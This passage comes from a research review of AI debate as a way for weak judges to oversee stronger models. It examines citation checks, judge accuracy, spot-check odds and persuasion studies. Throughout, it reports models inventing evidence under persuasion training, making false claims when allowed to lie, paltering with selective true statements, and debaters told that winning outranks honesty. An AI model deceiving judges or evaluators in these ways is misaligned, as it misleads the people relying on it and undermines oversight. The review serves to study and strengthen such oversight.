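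The researchers collected the sources in advance from the top 15 Google results for each claim. They wanted material for both sides and often had to search unreliable websites to find pages that supported the false side. GPT-4o then expanded the search snippets so that the debaters had enough to cite.

Rahman and colleagues write that they took care to reflect the original pages, but they don't report how accurate the expanded texts were. If GPT-4o added a detail that wasn't on the page, a debater could repeat the expanded text faithfully and still cite a page that didn't support the claim. Hirsch and colleagues traced an error of this kind to the search summaries in a deep research agent.

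The debaters also labeled their own evidence. They were told to put key evidence inside "v_evidence" tags and add the web address. The tag resembles the "v_quote" label that Khan and colleagues' software gave to verified quotations, but no software checked the evidence debaters tagged. In a second part of the study, some of the AI judges were told that evidence counted as verified if it had both the tag and an address, so a debater could meet that definition through formatting alone.

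Rahman and colleagues describe no check of the debaters' citations against the supplied texts or the original pages, and they give no citation error rate. Wrong links, invented details and overstated findings could have reached the judges. The debaters were told that misrepresenting evidence would lead to deductions, but also that winning was "the primary objective, not absolute honesty". An opponent with the same supplied texts could catch a misquotation, but not an error that GPT-4o had made when expanding those texts.

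Debate still improved the judges' accuracy, which rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent over 448 sessions. Over 448 consultancy sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The final accuracy gap between debate and consultancy was about 15 points for judges with mainstream views, but under 5 points and not statistically significant for skeptical judges.

Some of debate's advantage may come from how the judges were chosen. All 68 took part in the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Judges were about as accurate before the debates as before the consultancies, so the selected judges didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had more practice.

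In consultancy, one-sided arguments that cite sources can mislead judges. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the correct answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the correct answer at the end of only 49.3 percent of these sessions. The study had no condition without citations, so how much the sources contributed to this result is unknown.

In one of these sessions, the claim was that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. The claim was true, and the judge began 75 percent confident that it was. The consultant, arguing that it was false, cited a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou, China. The consultant said the study suggested that air conditioning might have helped droplets spread, but blamed the direction of the airflow and "not the air conditioning itself". The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that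 can contain the virus. The consultant conceded that they can, but said this didn't mean they spread infectious droplets. The judge ended up 100 percent confident that the claim was false.

This did not require an invented source. Without opening the study, a debate opponent could have pointed out that it was evidence for the claim.

### Debates without sources

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known developments in science and technology. The paper doesn't mention giving the debaters documents or a search tool, so their facts presumably came from the model's parameters.

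This is close to the situation that Khan and colleagues warned about. One topic was supersonic passenger aircraft, and a debater defending a false statement had to argue as if such aircraft had never existed. It might, for example, have to describe a commercial flight's accident in 2000 as a failed test flight that showed the idea was unworkable. A quick search would settle this, but judges had only the two debaters' accounts.

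The researchers analyzed 507 human decisions from five experiments. In the main comparison, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after consultancy. The debate percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 judges before the debate and 53 after it. The rise is statistically significant, but with so few judges, 57.6 percent isn't clearly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The debate group also started 10 points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

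In another test, judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy was 7.9 points higher than before, but the *p*-value was 1.0, so the result is no evidence of an effect. The paper nevertheless presents it as evidence that the benefit carries over.

Results were mixed for AI judges weaker than the debaters, and most settings brought no comparable gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had less to gain from a debate than the human judges did.

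The gap between 57.6 percent here and 88 percent in Khan and colleagues' experiment can't be attributed to verified quotations alone, because the questions differed and about half the judges in the newer study started with a false belief about the topic. That study measured the judges' answers and confidence, so it can't show whether the sources debaters mentioned were real.

### When does a critic help a weak judge?

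*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) offers a possible reason for mixed results with AI judges. In its experiments on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the problem and the whole solution, so neither side controlled the evidence.

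Compared with consultancy, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if two conditions hold:

- The critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
- The judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarize.

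In the successful pairings, critics gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the proposed program would fail. The share of wrong solutions that judges accepted then fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did much less checking of its own when it had a critic.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. Removing the later rounds, in which each side answered the other, made no measurable difference, so one good critique gave most of the benefit.

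The tasks had no citations, but the second condition matters when debaters cite sources. If one debater objects that a source doesn't support the other's claim, a judge who can't open the source can rely only on what the two debaters say about it.

Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's advantage in the story experiments weakens when the judge can read the story. They infer that some of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge assess it. This is another reason not to expect the same benefit when the debaters' evidence may be wrong.

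### Which errors could reach the judge?

| Experiment | What debaters could cite | What was checked | Could an invented source or quotation pass? | Could selective evidence pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Excerpts from one story | Exact wording | No | Yes, if the opponent missed it |
| Khan and colleagues | Excerpts from one story | Exact wording, by string match | Only if the judge believed unverified quotations | Yes, if the opponent missed it |
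| Rahman and colleagues | Expanded snippets from web pages | No check described | Yes | Yes |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | No sources supplied | No check described | Yes | Yes |
| Elasky and colleagues | The problem and solution in front of the judge | Whatever the judge chose to work through | Not applicable | Less easily, because the judge saw everything |

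None of these five experiments had debaters search the live web or measured how often the cited sources supported the debaters' claims. The closest figure is Khan and colleagues' count of verified and unverified quotations, which shows only whether the quoted words were in the story.

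## How far can a judge rely on an AI debater's citation?

A judge should rely on an AI debater's citation only after someone has opened the source, and then only for the statement it supports, because a debater can build a misleading case from accurate citations. There is no measured error rate for debaters' citations, so any answer has to combine evidence from other settings with inference about debate.

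### Do the audited rates apply to debaters?

Users ask answer engines and research agents for information, but a debater is told to win, and one of the two must defend a false answer.

Some errors probably still carry over because they come from how models produce citations. A model that merges two web addresses into a new one, or drops a reference while condensing its notes, could easily do the same in a debate. The audited rates are therefore a reasonable but rough first guess for the debater with the true answer. Among the leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested, the share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 39 to 77 percent.

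The debater with the false answer will usually find fewer good sources, so it has more reason to overstate what its sources say, invent sources or pick them selectively. But a debater whose opponent will open its sources has a reason to be careful, which could lower error rates on both sides. Both points are inferences. Experiments on persuasion partly support the first, but they involved no opposing debater, so they can't test the second.

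### Does optimizing for persuasion make models less accurate?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. An automatic grader with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated well with those of professional fact-checkers (0.84).

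The most persuasive of eight prompts told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. With this prompt, 62 percent of claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other prompts. GPT-4.5 was also less accurate with this prompt, falling from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn, the chat model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. For open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the AI made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. Across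 all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0 percent, or about one, were inaccurate.

The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose slightly, but it became no more persuasive. Another method, training models on transcripts of earlier persuasive conversations, made them more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

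Listeners provide little protection against inaccurate claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters. Across 13 conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness, versus 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. Listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

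Some models in that study were more accurate than the human persuaders, so it doesn't show that persuasive models have to be inaccurate. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it. Word limits might therefore be a partial remedy in debates too.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a contest before a judge. The experiment used 1,221 historical cases from London's Central Criminal Court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. In training, the prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in conviction rose.

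When a juror started at a 10 percent probability of conviction, the smallest model raised that probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of invented claims of evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. Training also made the models worse at recognizing invented claims. When the researchers asked whether an invented claim was a true fact about the case, later versions of a model accepted more of the same claims than earlier versions did. Models also accepted more invented claims when the researchers asked in the middle of the trial than when they asked separately.

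A debater may therefore cite nonexistent evidence without realizing it. Extra training made the models almost perfect at spotting invented evidence, but they still used about as many deceptive and coercive tactics as before. Deducting points for each such tactic cut the total by more than half and reduced coercion more than deception, but it also made the models considerably less persuasive.

The models had four to eight billion parameters, and no defense lawyer was present to object. The model that played the juror also counted the inventions, so the exact numbers are less certain than the large increase.

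### Do models argue differently for a side they don't believe?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o arguing for conspiracy theories with GPT-4o arguing against them. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the model argued one side, with permission to lie. A fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false, so arguing for one usually meant defending a false answer.

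GPT-4o made explicitly false claims 22.8 percent of the time when arguing for the theories and 4.5 percent when arguing against them. Participants' views shifted about as far in either direction (11.9 and 12.9 points on a 100-point scale). Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the rates of false claims to 5.9 and 4.0 percent.

Newer models varied widely. When the models were told to support the conspiracy and allowed to invent evidence, 88.6 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false, as were 82.1 percent of Grok 4's and 40.7 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.2's rate was only 3.6 percent, but it usually argued against the conspiracy despite its instructions, so its rate doesn't show how accurate it would be if it defended a false answer.

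In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied models' beliefs instead of truth, using moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed answer. They treated a model's most frequent answer in five runs as its belief and dropped questions where rewording changed any model's answer. Four models then debated the remaining 145 questions before a weaker AI judge.

All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it tended to prefer those that went against the model's beliefs. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they generally offered more evidence, though nobody checked whether that evidence was real. A judge therefore shouldn't take a well-documented argument as a sign that the debater believes it.

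Carro and colleagues see the wins as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The judge's own views could also explain the wins. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge picked the same side of a given question about 85 percent of the time, whichever model argued it. If the judge happened to share the debaters' views, the debaters would win more often when defending those views, even if they argued no better.

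### What can a spot check find?

The following calculation is an illustration. Suppose a debater cites ten sources, two of which don't support its claims, and the judge opens three at random. The chance that all three are good is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 0.47

so the judge has a 53 percent chance of finding at least one bad citation.

| Citations the judge opens | Chance of finding at least one of the two bad ones |
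|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 7 | 93% |

This assumes that the judge recognizes every bad citation they check. If the judge recognizes only four out of five, the chance with three checks falls to 44 percent.

Random checks also treat all citations as equally important. If the debater's whole case rests on one of the ten, three random checks have a 30 percent chance of including it, so the judge would do better to open that citation first.

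A debater can give a bad citation and still have the right answer. If an honest debater gives ten citations, each with an independent 80 percent chance of being sound, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one is bad. How strongly a bad citation counts against a debater depends on how much more often a dishonest debater's citations fail.

### What is a passed check worth?

A likelihood ratio expresses this difference:

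likelihood ratio = chance of this result if the debater has the right answer ÷ chance of this result if the debater has the wrong answer

The judge multiplies the odds that the debater is right by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, while a ratio of 2 turns even odds into two to one, or a 67 percent chance that the debater is right.

Each row of the table assumes a judge who thinks the two debaters are equally likely to be right and then checks one citation. The first four rows use invented rates. The last two use the rates of explicitly false claims for GPT-4o from Costello and colleagues, and count any other claim as a pass. Those rates come from fact-checking claims rather than checking citations, so they give only a rough idea of how much the two sides' rates might differ.

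| Check | Right side passes | Wrong side passes | Chance that the debater is right after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link works | 98% | 96% | 50.5% | 33% |
| Source supports claim, no difference between sides | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Source supports claim, moderate difference | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Source supports claim, large difference | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Claim not explicitly false, lying allowed | 95.5% | 77.2% | 55% | 16% |
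| Claim not explicitly false, accuracy required | 96.0% | 94.1% | 50.5% | 40% |

A working link is very weak evidence that the debater citing it is right. Links worked at least 94 percent of the time for the leading models that Onweller and colleagues tested. If that holds for the debater who is wrong, the other debater's links can be at most 1 ÷ 0.94 times as likely to work. A working link would then raise the judge's confidence in the debater citing it from 50 percent to at most 51.5 percent. With the worst rate that Rao and colleagues found, where 18.5 percent of addresses didn't open, the limit is 55 percent. A dead link could be more informative, but many dead links once worked.

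A passed support check should raise the judge's confidence in a debater only to the extent that debaters who are right pass more often than those who are wrong. With the moderate difference in the table, three passes in a row would raise that confidence to 70 percent if the results were independent. But errors cluster, so the second and third passes usually add less than the first.

When most of the right side's citations pass, a failure can be much stronger evidence than a pass, but the judge has to be sure that the failure is real. In Leung and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly failed about 32 percent of supported citations and wrongly passed about 3 percent of unsupported ones. With those error rates and the moderate difference, a failure would lower the judge's confidence only to 44 percent, compared with 33 percent if the grader made no errors.

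### Will the opponent expose bad citations?

The judge may not need random checks, because the opponent has a reason to find the worst citation and point it out. The judge can then open one page instead of ten. A debater who is exposed can also lose the debate for it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges usually ruled firmly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, although nobody had told them to. Khan and colleagues instructed their debaters to mention when the other side gave no direct quotations.

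This works on the open web only if the opponent can read the same page the debater read. Paywalls and later edits can prevent that. Rahman and colleagues gave both debaters the same texts in advance, which avoids the problem in an experiment but limits what either side can find.

The opponent also needs enough space to answer. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, describes misleading arguments that look plausible and take a long time to refute. A debater could use them to stall until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. The persuasion results make this worry more concrete, since an opponent who faces 22 claims and has space to answer five must leave 17 unanswered.

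Speaking order also matters. In debates where one side spoke after the other, Carro and colleagues found that the judge favored the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. If a debater introduces a new citation in the last turn, the opponent cannot reply to it. Banning new sources in that turn would ensure that every citation could be challenged at least once.

The opponent may notice a citation error that the debater misses. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from an outside source. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. That is a good reason to have a second model check citations rather than ask the debater to check its own.

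But a second model may misread a page in the same way as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

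Debate experiments often use one model for both sides, which should make shared errors most likely. Assigning opposite answers might reduce the problem, because the opponent may question a reading that it would otherwise accept, but none of these three papers tested that. Pairing models from different developers would be a sensible precaution, though it wouldn't make their errors independent.

Finally, the judge has to be able to settle the dispute, which is hard without the source. One debater might claim that a trial of velorin, the fictitious asthma tablet, found fewer deaths, and the other might reply that the trial did not count deaths. The dishonest debater can also accuse the honest one of misquoting. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reports that one of the judges' errors was to believe a dishonest debater who claimed the honest one had lied.

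Costello and colleagues' results may look more encouraging, but their participants had help that a debate judge lacks. After GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, a second conversation that corrected its false claims lowered belief by 15.4 points, to below where it had started. The participants learned that the first AI had misled them, so they knew which account to trust.

Quotation-matching software could settle part of the dispute about velorin by confirming that the report contains the sentence "We did not collect data on deaths". The judge would still have to decide what the sentence means in context, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gives little reason to expect weak AI judges to resolve disagreements reliably.

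### What if every citation is accurate but selective?

Instead of inventing evidence, a debater that expects checks can cite only real sources, describe each one correctly and leave out everything that hurts its case. Its links, quotations and individual claims would all pass, and the case might also pass a test for smoothing.

There is direct evidence that an AI can persuade people by using true statements to give a false impression, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. When instructed to use only accurate arguments, GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about two-fifths of its effect without the instruction. In the quarter of the original GPT-4o conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, about as much as in the others. Even these conversations were rarely perfectly accurate, so false claims may have contributed something,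 but the effect clearly didn't depend on a large number of them.

The usual reply is that the opponent can cite the omitted evidence. This works best when a single document can refute the claim. If one debater claims that velorin succeeded in all five of its trials, the opponent needs to cite only the one that failed.

The reverse case, in which velorin did succeed in all five, is harder for the honest debater, who has to establish five results while the opponent only has to avoid helping. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* uses this kind of question, in which several facts must all hold, to show how a debate can be difficult for the honest side. If the debate has too few turns, the judge may never see the complete case.

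The judge's reasoning also matters. The same paper considers a judge who treats each argument as if it had turned up independently, ignoring that the debaters chose what to show. Such a judge could count three favorable trials as three separate reasons to believe in velorin, even if the debater had searched through 20 to find them. A better judge would ask what else the debater could have cited and whether the opponent had a fair chance to find it.

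If the opponent did have that chance, its silence is some evidence that no unfavorable trial exists. Suppose the judge thinks such a trial is as likely to exist as not, and that the opponent would find and cite it 70 percent of the time if it existed. If the opponent cites no such trial, the chance that one exists falls from 50 percent to 0.3 ÷ 1.3, or 23 percent. If the opponent would find and cite it only 20 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 44 percent. Khan and colleagues' debaters often missed the decisive passage even in a single short story, so a judge shouldn't assume a high success rate.
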